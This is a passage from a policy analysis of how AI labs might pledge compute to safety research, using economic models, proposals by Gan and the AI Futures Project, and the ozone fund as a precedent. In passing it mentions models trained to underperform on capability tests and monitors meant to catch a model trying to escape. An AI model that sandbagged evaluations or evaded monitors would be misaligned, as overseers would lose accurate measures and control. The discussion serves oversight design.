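At that value the gap is (1 − ρ²)σ_N². The best partial index is therefore never worse than a fixed amount or a full percentage, and it is better than a fixed amount whenever the two quantities are correlated at all.

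Suppose the three labs expect to have 6,000 units of compute in year 3, with a standard deviation of 3,000, and expect the need to be 300 units, with a standard deviation of 100. Five percent of their compute then has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 150, so a percentage pledge typically comes closer to the need than a fixed pledge only if the correlation between compute and need is above 0.75. The table gives the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) for three correlations.

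| Correlation | Gap with a fixed 300 units | Gap with 5 percent of compute | Gap with the best partial index | What the best partial index promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 units | 132 units | 87 units | 200 units plus 1.7 percent of compute |
| 0.75 | 100 units | 100 units | 66 units | 150 units plus 2.5 percent of compute |
| 0.9 | 100 units | 74 units | 44 units | 120 units plus 3 percent of compute |

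Nobody appears to have estimated the correlation between an AI lab's compute and its need for safety work, and doing so would require regular assessments of that need. The need for some safety work probably follows compute closely, because monitoring costs rise with the number of users and experiments cost more on larger models. The need for other work may be less closely tied to compute. If researchers found that a common training method makes models deceptive, the need could jump in a year when compute grew as forecast. If a lab doubled its data centres because its chatbot became popular, the need for alignment experiments might hardly change.

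A single lab's compute also rises and falls with its market share, which has little to do with how much safety research the world needs. The combined compute of the leading labs is probably less erratic, so it might be a better base for a pledge. But a lab's obligation would not shrink if it lost customers.

Under the rule, a surplus of 50 units is as bad as a shortage of 50. Most people who worry about AI risk would consider the shortage worse, and they can raise either pledge to build in a margin. A moderate correlation is still a reason to pledge a fixed amount plus a small percentage, a form no AI company has yet used.

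### Where the rule comes from

Environmental economists faced the same choice decades earlier. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who doesn't know what it will cost firms to pollute less. The regulator can tax each tonne of pollution, which limits what firms pay to avoid a tonne but leaves total pollution uncertain, or cap the total, which leaves the cost uncertain. *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) summarises Weitzman's answer as saying that a tax works better than a cap when marginal benefits are relatively flat compared with marginal costs. Marginal benefits are flat if the last tonne avoided is worth about as much as the first.

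The choice between a fixed sum and a fixed quantity is similar, though the parallel is loose because a taxed firm adjusts how much it cleans up, while a contributor with a fixed budget spends all of it. If the hundredth unit of safety compute is worth about as much as the fiftieth, researchers lose little when higher prices reduce what a fixed budget buys for a year, and they can make up the shortfall when prices fall. But some work is worth little unless it is complete. A lab that can afford to monitor only half of its users' traffic leaves the other half open to misuse, so a pledge for monitoring should fix the quantity.

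The comparison between a fixed quantity and a percentage came later, with climate policy. A government can limit its emissions to a number of tonnes, or to a number of tonnes per unit of economic output. The second kind of limit, known as an intensity target, allows more emissions when the economy grows faster than expected. In *Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps*, Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003) compared the two when future emissions and output are uncertain. Without that uncertainty, a government could set both limits to allow the same number of tonnes. Ellerman and Sue Wing recommended neither form, though they noted that environmental regulators use intensity limits much more widely.

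Newell and Pizer then compared a fixed quantity with one proportional to an index such as output, judging both against the quantity that would have been best with hindsight. To apply their test, divide the index's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) by that of the best quantity, then divide the result by the correlation between the two. The indexed quantity does better if the answer is below about two. When the means are equal, this condition is the rule derived above for X and N. Coefficients of variation make the condition easier to apply, because a drafter can compare compute in millions of chip-hours with a need in dollars without converting either.

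In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies Weitzman's distinction to AI. According to Gan, rules that fix shares of compute also fix when new capabilities arrive, so all the uncertainty about safety research falls on the level of risk. A limit on risk instead keeps the danger within bounds and lets the delay vary. In Gan's simulations, a risk limit that delays AI development by a year under the standard assumptions about safety research would delay it by 25 months if the research were half as productive. A contributor who promises a percentage knows what it will contribute and when, but nobody knows how much the contribution will improve safety.

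### The percentages people have proposed

The best-known proposals ask for much more than 5 percent. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (recounted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). They were concerned that safety research is lagging while advanced AI brings extreme risks, including a loss of human control.

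The size of a one-third pledge depends on the base. If the three labs in the example used half of their compute for research and development, as OpenAI did in 2025, a third of that half would be 333 units, more than three times the assessed need. It would also be a large change from current practice. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, so a third would be more than five times as much. A research budget also includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers much work that wouldn't make a powerful system easier to control. A company that adopted the proposal word for word would still have to define which resources the third is taken from and which work counts toward it.

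*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a more detailed scheme of legal minimums, although the group thinks an agreement among companies might be enough for some of its ideas. An AI company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, but the minimum for customers would let the company keep earning money from chips it could no longer use to build stronger models. The company could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits.

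The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, or the labs' original 100 units in the running example. The group chose a low starting point because regulators will find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. At 5 percent, the loss would be small even if companies effectively used it all for capability research. Companies would have to publish the work, which would discourage them from using the compute for discoveries they want to keep secret. Once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would rise to about 25 percent, or 500 units.

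The government would also measure what the companies' models can do, for example with Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and adjust the minimums if progress was faster or slower than intended, so the scheme is more than a flat share of resources. The dangers come from what AI systems can do, so measured capability is probably a better guide to the need for safety resources than the number of chips a company owns. However, companies could train their models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this, partly by training the models further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

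The group criticizes its own percentages. It argues that a constant limit on capability research slows progress at the wrong time, because most of the extra months come while AI systems are still fairly weak. A delay is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and governance.

Gan's equations show why the delay comes early. Suppose a lab cuts the share of its compute devoted to capability research from half to a quarter. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so at first the lab progresses at 71 percent of its normal pace. But its compute doubles every six months. Because the lab reaches each later stage behind schedule, it has more compute by then than it would have had on time. Its pace at the last stage is about 90 percent of normal, and it finishes four months late. Because most of the delay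 comes early, the AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk if competent assessors existed to enforce it.

### What a share of compute buys in Gan's model

Gan uses a model of compute allocation to estimate how a given percentage affects safety. A lab in the model starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If it keeps these shares, which Gan calls full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In Gan's main scenario, the chance that humans lose control of AI during those months is 75 percent.

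Part of the danger builds up with every month that the lab operates a model, and part comes with each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both by adding to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Each additional 0.69 of knowledge therefore halves the danger. How fast the lab learns depends on s, the share of compute it gives to safety research:

learning speed, relative to full speed = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

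Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because the lab learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5 to 20 percent speeds it up by only half.

A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. In the main comparisons, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than a year late.

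#### Who gives up the compute

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps AI progress on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. However, the lab also operates each dangerous model for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones. On balance, a percentage point of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers.

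Whether that is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips once the lab has finished. If they can all serve customers immediately, customers lose about 68 percent more when a point is taken from research than when it is taken from them directly, so customers are the better source. If the chips are unsuited to serving customers, customers lose slightly less when the point comes from research, and danger falls by more, so research should contribute as well. The break-even point is where the finished lab can use 63.5 percent of its compute for customers.

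This answer depends on how much of its compute the lab already uses for research. If that share is above 64 percent, the lab loses less by taking the safety compute from research in either case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and on that basis Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slower capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. The answer also depends on the model's assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers. This suggests that a pledge should name the source of the compute, because "five percent for safety" has quite different effects if it comes from the chatbot's capacity rather than the next training run.

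#### A constant share and an early one

In the main scenario, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. The table compares schedules that all cut customer services by 11.5 percent and leave capability research unchanged.

| Schedule | Share of compute for safety | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
| Constant | 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
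| One change | 25.8 percent, then 5 percent once the lab is three tenths of the way to the final capability | 52 percent |
| Twelve stages | more than a third at the start, down to 5 percent by the halfway point | 51 percent |

Safety research is more useful early, when its findings can protect every later model, than near the end, when little of the path remains. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

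Changing the percentage once captures more than four fifths of the twelve-stage schedule's advantage over a constant share. A pledge with two percentages and a switching date is also easier to write than one with twelve percentages. The ranking holds if the starting risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the constant share reduces it to 16 percent and the twelve-stage schedule reduces it to 14 percent.

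#### Fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works

Real contributors have to choose a percentage without knowing how much safety it will produce. Gan tests how much this uncertainty worsens results, using 13 versions of the safety technology. The versions differ in how productive research is, whether old knowledge loses its value as models improve, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. Gan picks the constant shares whose worst result across the 13 versions is least bad, then compares them in each version with the best constant shares for that version, which a fully informed regulator would pick.

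In the ten versions without capability spillover, choosing in advance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, or 1.13 points when Gan also varies other assumptions, such as the length of the period. In the versions with spillover, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. The largest increase in those versions is between 4.8 and 8.4 points, depending on how much service customers may lose and what happens to the chips afterwards.

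Spillover from safety work to capability barely makes the fixed rule more dangerous. In the main scenario, the rule leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe with spillover and 58.1 percent without. The loss comes from additional safety research that the rule leaves undone. When safety work also speeds up capability, it delays customers' better models less, so an informed regulator would have chosen more safety research. A pledge could allow for this with a clause that raises the percentage if an auditor finds that the safety work has improved the company's products.

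Gan compares constant shares only with each other, so the 0.28 does not mean that a constant share is nearly as good as an early one. A well-chosen percentage can also be far too small. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent under the fixed rule. The labs would have picked the right share for what customers were willing to give up, but almost none of the need would be met.

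#### How far to trust the numbers

All of these percentages rest on assumed judgments, as Gan acknowledges. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. Gan also used those figures to set the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumed the starting shares, the diminishing returns and how danger grows with capability. The model also has only one lab, so it leaves out how rivals would respond. It is more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting the chance of catastrophe.

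In Gan's main scenario, learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not on the amount. Researchers given five percent of a company's chips learn no more per month after the company has grown eightfold than they did before. This assumes that the need grows in step with compute, which is the best possible case for a percentage pledge. Gan tests another version in which the amount matters too. The same fixed rule then leaves a 35 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 58 percent, largely because researchers learn faster as the stock of chips grows. Under those conditions, a company could lower its percentage over time and still make faster progress on safety than it did at first.

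### Early or late

The AI Futures Project wants to gain extra time by slowing capability research late, when AI is strongest. Gan's best schedules put safety research early, but in Gan's main scenario the extra compute comes from customers and capability research isn't slowed. The two recommendations are therefore largely compatible. A lab could follow both by shifting customers' compute to safety at the start and slowing its capability research near the end.

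Gan and the AI Futures Project still differ on when to slow capability research. In Gan's model, when customers may lose more service, it becomes worthwhile to slow this research, mostly at the start. An early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later AI model, and the lab spends that time with a model that isn't yet very dangerous, whereas a late delay means waiting with a dangerous one in operation. The AI Futures Project argues, in effect, that late months are worth more because AI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research.

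The main question is how much safety research will benefit from better models. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that over the 18 months better models make capability research ten times as productive for the same compute but don't make safety research any more productive. This combination is strange, because anyone who expects AI to speed up one kind of research should expect it to help at least somewhat with the other.

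In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan relaxes the assumption for a single 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety. The best time to pause is at the start, whether productivity stays constant or triples over the period. If half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final models, the best start moves to month 2. If productivity also triples, it moves to month 9, but pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only three more than pausing immediately.

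An early schedule therefore looks reasonable unless safety research becomes several times more productive and its early results go out of date. The AI Futures Project may well expect both, since it is planning for AI that outperforms the best human researchers. A tripling would then be a cautious guess, and a lab that had spent most of its safety compute in the first few months would regret it. A pledge can start early and leave room for this possibility:

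> When the evaluator finds that Lab A's models can do all of its software engineering, Lab A will raise the share of its compute that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, taking the extra compute from serving customers. The share returns to 5 percent at the next capability milestone named in the annex, unless the evaluator finds that stronger models have made safety research several times more productive and that earlier results no longer fully apply to these models. In that case the share stays at 25 percent, and Lab A will take the extra compute from capability research.

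The evaluator's finding would be a matter of judgment, because nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

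## Estimating how much safety research is needed

An assessor can estimate the need for safety research without knowing how much risk each month of it removes. In the bottom-up method, the assessor lists the work researchers should do and adds up the resources it requires. In the top-down method, the assessor starts from the highest risk people will accept and estimates how much research would keep the risk from AI companies below that level. Bottom-up estimates are currently more practical, and the fund that helps developing countries protect the ozone layer has relied on them for years. Even when an estimate is good, contributors can still agree to pay less than the estimated need.

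### The steps of an assessment

An assessment takes seven steps. The table fills them in for the three labs in year 3, when the need has tripled.

| Step | Entry for the three labs |
|---|---|
| State the goal | Test every new model before release, complete an agreed list of alignment experiments and monitor all customer traffic |
| List the work | Evaluations, experiments and monitoring |
| Estimate the quantities | 140, 100 and 60 units of compute |
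| Price them | $600 million, at $2 million a unit |
| Give a range | 200 to 400 units |
| Set a review date | Every October, and within 30 days of any model passing a named capability threshold |
| Name the assessor | A panel of five with no financial ties to the labs or to the researchers who receive the compute |

The choice of goal affects the estimate more than anything else. An engineer who knows how much traffic a lab handles can estimate the cost of monitoring all of it, but nobody can do that for a goal like "make AI safe". Estimating quantities before prices keeps a jump in chip rental prices from reopening the argument about how much work is needed.

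The assessor also needs information that only the labs have, such as how many models they plan to release. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls for AI companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers. Hardly any law requires this today, and the report doesn't recommend such a law. A pledge therefore has to give the assessor a contractual right to see the figures.

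### Adding up the work

A bottom-up estimate specifies the number of tasks in each kind of work and the compute per task. The numbers here, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Work | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 20 models at 2 units each: 40 units | 28 models at 5 units each: 140 units |
| Experiments | 70 experiments at 0.5 units each: 35 units | 100 experiments at 1 unit each: 100 units |
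| Monitoring | 2.5 percent of the 1,000 units that serve customers: 25 units | 2 percent of 3,000 units: 60 units |
| Total | 100 units | 300 units |

This breakdown lets a contributor see which assumptions matter. Half of the increase comes from evaluations, mostly because testing one model takes 5 units instead of 2. The number of models matters much less. The total need in year 3 would be 216 units if testing a model still took 2 units, and 440 if it took 10.

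The assessor also has to allow for failed and preliminary runs. Without them, the 100 units for experiments might shrink to 50.

The range depends on whether the errors are connected. Suppose the standard deviations for evaluations, experiments and monitoring in year 3 are 70, 65 and 30 units. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, some of them cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is

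√(70² + 65² + 30²) ≈ 100 units

If the three amounts vary independently, one standard deviation either side of 300 gives the range of 200 to 400 in the first table. But a single surprise could raise all three. If models turned out much more capable than expected, they would probably need longer tests, larger experiments and closer monitoring. If the amounts were perfectly correlated, the standard deviations would add up to 165 and the range would be 135 to 465. Assessors who publish a range should say how correlated they assume the amounts to be.

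A more serious weakness of the bottom-up method is that it lists only work somebody has thought of, so finishing everything on the list might still leave AI systems far too dangerous.

### Working back from a risk ceiling

A risk ceiling is a limit on the chance of catastrophe that a company may create in a given period. The top-down need is the smallest amount of safety research that keeps the assessed risk under the ceiling.

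Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent per lab per month. Without any safety research, each lab would create a risk of 4 percent a month, and every 150 units of research, shared among the labs, cut that risk in half. If r₀ is the risk without research, c the ceiling and h the number of units that halve the risk, then the need is

N = h · log₂(r₀ / c)

The labs have to halve the risk twice, so they need 300 units. This matches the bottom-up total by design, but two real estimates could easily be far apart. If the risk without research were 8 percent instead of 4, the need would rise to 450 units. If research were half as productive, the need would rise from 300 to 600. With diminishing returns, as in Gan's model, each halving would take more research than the last. The result therefore depends heavily on h.

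The most developed proposal for a ceiling on risk comes from the AI Futures Project. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to an AI company that its employees have. Each would estimate the risk of the company's operations over a specific future period, because waiting to learn from an irreversible catastrophe would be too late. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

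The group bases its 1 percent figure on the same illustrative case that Gan uses, in which the risk at full speed is 75 percent. It supposes that rules in the US alone could reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead, or roughly 1 percent per month for each of three leading companies. Over 18 months, the combined risk from three companies at that rate is 42 percent. But if the rules also delayed development by a year, which is about as much time as the group thinks the US could gain on its own, the companies would run for 30 months and the total risk would reach 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would then require a monthly ceiling of 0.57 percent per company, so a monthly ceiling also needs an end date or a limit on total risk.

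The group admits that 1 percent is enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures of one in a billion per flight-hour. The 40 percent figure is an estimate of what the US could achieve, and the group doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable. A needs assessment that bases its goal on what seems achievable will produce a lower estimate of need whenever a stricter goal looks hard to reach.

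How estimates are combined can also change the assessed need. Suppose three assessors review the same 300-unit plan and put the monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent. The median is 1 percent, which just meets the ceiling, so the plan is sufficient. The average is about 2.1 percent, and the labs would need nearly 160 more units to bring it down to the ceiling. An average gives a worried assessor more influence, which may be right when the possible harm is so large, but it also gives companies a strong reason to lobby that assessor. The AI Futures Project expects such pressure and thinks it will be hard to build an institution that can resist it.

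The main drawback of using a risk ceiling as a resource pledge is that a company can stay under it without giving researchers anything. It can slow down, withdraw a dangerous model or switch to a safer but more expensive design. The AI Futures Project counts this freedom as an advantage, and it probably is one for a law. But the group warns that a ceiling on near-term risk may do too little for long-run alignment research, which many safety pledges are meant to fund.

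Fist and colleagues propose a trigger instead of a ceiling. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to making AI safer or society more resilient, but they could also go to serving customers and building new products. The proposal therefore helps settle when safety work should get more resources, but not how much. A drafter who borrows it should also specify how much would go to safety work, because a company could otherwise move all the resources to commercial products.

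### Safety cases and company risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to judge companies on such arguments. Safety cases can also help with a bottom-up estimate, because each gap in the argument points to remaining work. If a company claims that its monitors would catch a model trying to escape but has never tested this, the assessor can add the test to the list of work needed and estimate the resources it requires.

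Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 contains an argument of this kind. In one section, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6, like any of its less capable models, poses a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

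METR mainly criticized Anthropic's survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

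Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So two competent assessors can reach the same conclusion and still disagree about whether the company's evidence supports it. The disagreement didn't matter much here because the later evidence was reassuring. It would matter a great deal if a company's pledge depended on its own report and no later evidence had come in.

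The review is more useful for identifying what work is needed than for setting an amount. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more evidence that would give early warning of AI progress. An assessor could already estimate the cost of those items. But nobody can tell whether a risk described as "very low" is below a ceiling of 1 percent. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's wider report on risks at several companies doesn't quantify the risk either, and that a ceiling would require numbers.

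A good assessor is expensive. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, enough to pay for 184 staff under the institute's earlier plan. They expect that managing a response to automated AI research would take much more. Estimating the need for safety research would be only a small part of the center's work, but it requires the same skills.

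### Estimates and outcomes in the ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals the treaty restricts. An expert group, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, estimates what the fund will need for the next three years. Member governments then negotiate a total, and donor countries divide it using the UN scale of assessments, which sets their UN dues.

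Unlike any AI assessor, the panel has a goal already set by the treaty, which states the percentage by which each group of countries must cut each kind of chemical, and the deadline. For 2027 to 2029, the panel worked out the cuts that each country still had to make and multiplied them by the cost per unit cut in each industry. It took 15 percent off the manufacturing costs because the fund doesn't pay for foreign-owned factories. It then added the cost of preparing projects, checking results and running national offices.

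TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives a range of $1,282 million to $1,755 million. More than half of this $473 million gap comes from timing. The panel estimated the cost of cutting HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, over nine years and offered two ways of spreading that cost. Both total between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion, but one puts about $270 million more into the first three years. Someone assessing AI safety research needs could avoid some confusion by giving the total amount of work separately from the schedule.

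Governments discussed the estimate in July 2026 and agreed on further guidance for the panel, according to IISD, a research organisation that reports on environmental talks. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* includes requests to repeat the calculation with three different sets of costs and to produce a higher estimate for countries that use very little of the chemicals. The updated range was $1,230 million to $1,692 million, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*.

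In November the governments agreed on $695 million, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Only $360 million was new money, and the rest carried over from earlier years. The table compares this with the two previous periods, in millions of dollars.

| | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 475 | 525.6 | 360 |
| Carried over | 65 | 428.7 | 335 |
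| Interest | none listed | 10.7 | none listed |
| Total | 540 | 965 | 695 |

Funding for 2027 to 2029 therefore covers between 41 and 57 percent of the need, depending on which end of the panel's updated range is used. New money alone covers between 21 and 29 percent. The record 2024–2026 total was $425 million higher than the previous one, but new contributions rose by only about $51 million. A safety pledge should say whether unused compute hours from one year count towards the next, because a lab could otherwise announce the same hours twice.

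The low total for 2027 to 2029 doesn't mean the system has failed. Since 1991 the fund has approved $4.38 billion for more than 10,000 projects, and countries have completed 87 percent of them. The treaty has ended nearly all use of the older ozone-depleting chemicals. The panel provides a public figure that anyone can compare with the negotiated total. It can't make governments pay that figure, and the treaty's deadlines stay the same when they pay less.

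### Climate goals with and without an estimate

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries reduce emissions and adapt to climate change. The number was a political compromise and was not based on an assessment of need. By the OECD's count, the countries reached it in 2022, two years late.

The UN climate body's finance committee did not publish its first report on developing countries' needs until 2021, twelve years after the promise. The costs in those countries' own climate plans added up to almost $6 trillion up to 2030. The committee's 2024 report put the need at $455 billion to $584 billion a year. Many items in the plans had no cost attached, so the true total was probably higher. Later that year, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Even if developed countries reach $300 billion, that will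 be only 51 to 66 percent of the annual need the committee estimated in 2024.

The needs reports may have helped raise the goal, but did not determine it. The new goal is also vague about what counts toward it. The money can come from public or private sources, and according to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate spending, it is unclear whether payments for climate damage are included. A share of need means little unless the need and the contributions cover the same costs.

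Requests to a separate fund for such damage differ from an assessment of need. By November 2026, the fund had received 176 requests from 119 countries, totaling about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Countries had pledged $817 million, according to a Climate Funds Update (2026) briefing. That would cover 29 percent of the amount requested, but nobody knows what share of the need it would cover. Some countries may have asked for more than they could use, and others may not have asked because the fund had so little money.

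### How people bend an estimate

Recipients have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose safety researchers need 100 units for experiments but expect the labs to cut every request by a third. They ask for 150. Once the labs notice, they have a reason to keep cutting by a third, and a researcher who honestly asks for 100 gets 67. Everyone then has to exaggerate, and the assessor can no longer learn much from the requests.

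Contributors can lower the goal instead of disputing the numbers, through changes that might each sound reasonable on their own. If the labs change "every new model" to "every major release", the number of models to test in year 3 might fall from 28 to 7. If they change "all customer traffic" to "high-risk traffic", monitoring might shrink to a tenth. Together, the two changes would cut the need from 300 units to 141, and the labs could report full coverage with less than half of the original amount.

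Past spending can also distort the next estimate. In 1980 Martin Weitzman published an analysis of the ratchet effect, a problem familiar from planned economies. If a factory beats its target, the planners set a higher one next year, so the manager holds back. The same can happen to a lab. Suppose that every unit it gives beyond its obligation raises the obligation by λ units in every later year, and that the lab discounts future costs at a rate d. One extra unit then costs the lab as much as

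1 + λ / d units

If half of any extra contribution becomes permanent and the discount rate is 10 percent, giving one extra unit in a single year commits the contributor to the equivalent of six, which discourages giving extra. Recipients, in contrast, have an incentive to use more than they need. A safety team that leaves compute unused may get less next year, so it runs low-value experiments to use up its hours.

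In each of the eleven three-year periods from 1994 to 2026, governments contributed between $400 million and $526 million in new money to the ozone fund, even though the chemicals and deadlines changed. It seems more likely that each negotiation started from the last result than that the workload was steady. Advocates also start from past totals. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a total for 2027 to 2029 comparable to the previous $965 million, well below the bottom of the estimated range. Governments then agreed to $360 million in new money, the lowest of any period since 1994, so past spending is not a reliable minimum either.

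### Protecting the estimate

The best protection against the ratchet is to base each estimate on the work that remains and ignore what contributors paid last time. The governments' instructions to the ozone panel, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required a method "informed by, but independent of" the fund's own business plan. The governments also told the panel to use the costs of past projects, not only the cost limits in the fund's guidelines. For countries' use of HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants, the estimate based on past costs was $122 million, or 22 percent, lower than the one based on the guidelines. The instruction was sensible because actual costs are better evidence than limits, but the difference also shows that whoever writes the method can substantially change the result.

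Past costs are also unavailable for new kinds of work. The panel had too little experience with HFC projects to use past costs, so it relied on the guidelines. An assessor of AI safety research would have the same problem with most alignment experiments. Routine evaluations would be easier to assess because the labs' job logs record how much compute each test used, and checking requests against those logs would make exaggeration harder. Letting researchers return unused compute hours without reducing next year's estimate would remove one reason to waste them.

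To stop contributors from quietly lowering the goal, the pledge can require the assessor to publish the total need under both the old and new goals whenever the goal changes. In the example, the labs would have to explain why the need had fallen from 300 units to 141. This doesn't help if the labs write a weak goal into the first pledge, because there is no better one to compare it with.

Using several assessors helps if one of them is careless or too close to a company. The median of five estimates stays within the range of the other three even if two assessors are biased in the same direction. But all five may depend on the same company data, and an error in that data can make all their estimates wrong. METR found the miscounted survey answer because it examined the evidence as well as the conclusion, so assessors should have access to the underlying records.

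None of this forces contributors to pay. A share-of-need pledge can, if contributors agree in advance to be bound by the panel's figure, which the ozone governments have never done. Contributors will then care much more about the figure and put more pressure on the people who produce it.

### Whether anyone can measure the need for alignment research

Critics can fairly object that pledging a share of assessed need assumes someone can estimate that need. Nobody knows how hard it is to align a highly capable AI system. A few good ideas might solve the problem, or no amount of compute might be enough. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the difficulty, and Fist and colleagues consider the risks of automated AI research hard to evaluate with existing evidence. A panel that announced a need of 300 units could make a guess seem more authoritative than it is.

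The objection is strong against top-down estimates and against any estimate of the research required to solve alignment completely. Top-down estimates depend on a guess about how much risk each unit of research removes, and a small change in that guess can shift the estimated need by hundreds of units. It would be a mistake to make a company's obligations depend on such a figure today.

This objection is much weaker for the rest of the work. In year 3, evaluations and monitoring make up 200 of the 300 units, and an assessor can estimate both from the number of models, the length of the tests and the amount of traffic. Even for alignment experiments, a panel can work out the resources a particular research list would need without claiming that the list is sufficient. The other forms of pledge also depend on a guess about how much is enough. A lab that promises 5 percent of its compute has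 made that guess without showing its reasoning or setting a date to revise it.

A drafter can therefore treat the two kinds of work differently:

> Each year the three labs will together provide all the compute that the panel says evaluations and monitoring require. They will also provide at least 100 units for alignment experiments chosen by independent researchers. The panel may raise this minimum if it publishes its reasons, but it may not lower it on the ground that the need for alignment research is uncertain.

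## Adjusting the pledge when the cost of compute changes

An assessor can estimate how many models the labs should test in year 3, but the bill depends on what compute costs by then. If the pledge is a sum of money, the drafter can protect it with an index clause, which raises or lowers the sum in line with prices:

M(t) = M(0) × I(t)

M(0) is the original sum, and I(t) is a price index that equals 1 on the base date. If prices double, the contributor pays twice as much, so the researchers can do the same work as before. Choosing which price to follow is hard because different prices have moved in different directions. In the past few years, chip rents have risen and the best models have become more expensive to run, while the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold.

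### Price and quantity

An index clause preserves the amount of work that the money buys. It doesn't respond when researchers need to do more work. In the running example, the labs' $200 million buys 100 units of compute in year 0. If the price halves by year 3, an indexed pledge falls to $100 million and still buys 100 units, but the assessed need has risen to 300. To keep up with both changes, the labs also have to multiply by the growth in need:

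M(t) = M(0) × I(t) × N(t) / N(0)

That comes to $200 million × 0.5 × 3 = $300 million, which buys all 300 units at $1 million each.

The price index (I) should use the same unit as the assessed need (N). If the assessor counts the need in chip-hours, the index should follow the price of a chip-hour. If the index followed the cost of a completed test instead, and tests were getting longer, the labs would pay for the extra length twice, once through N and once through I.

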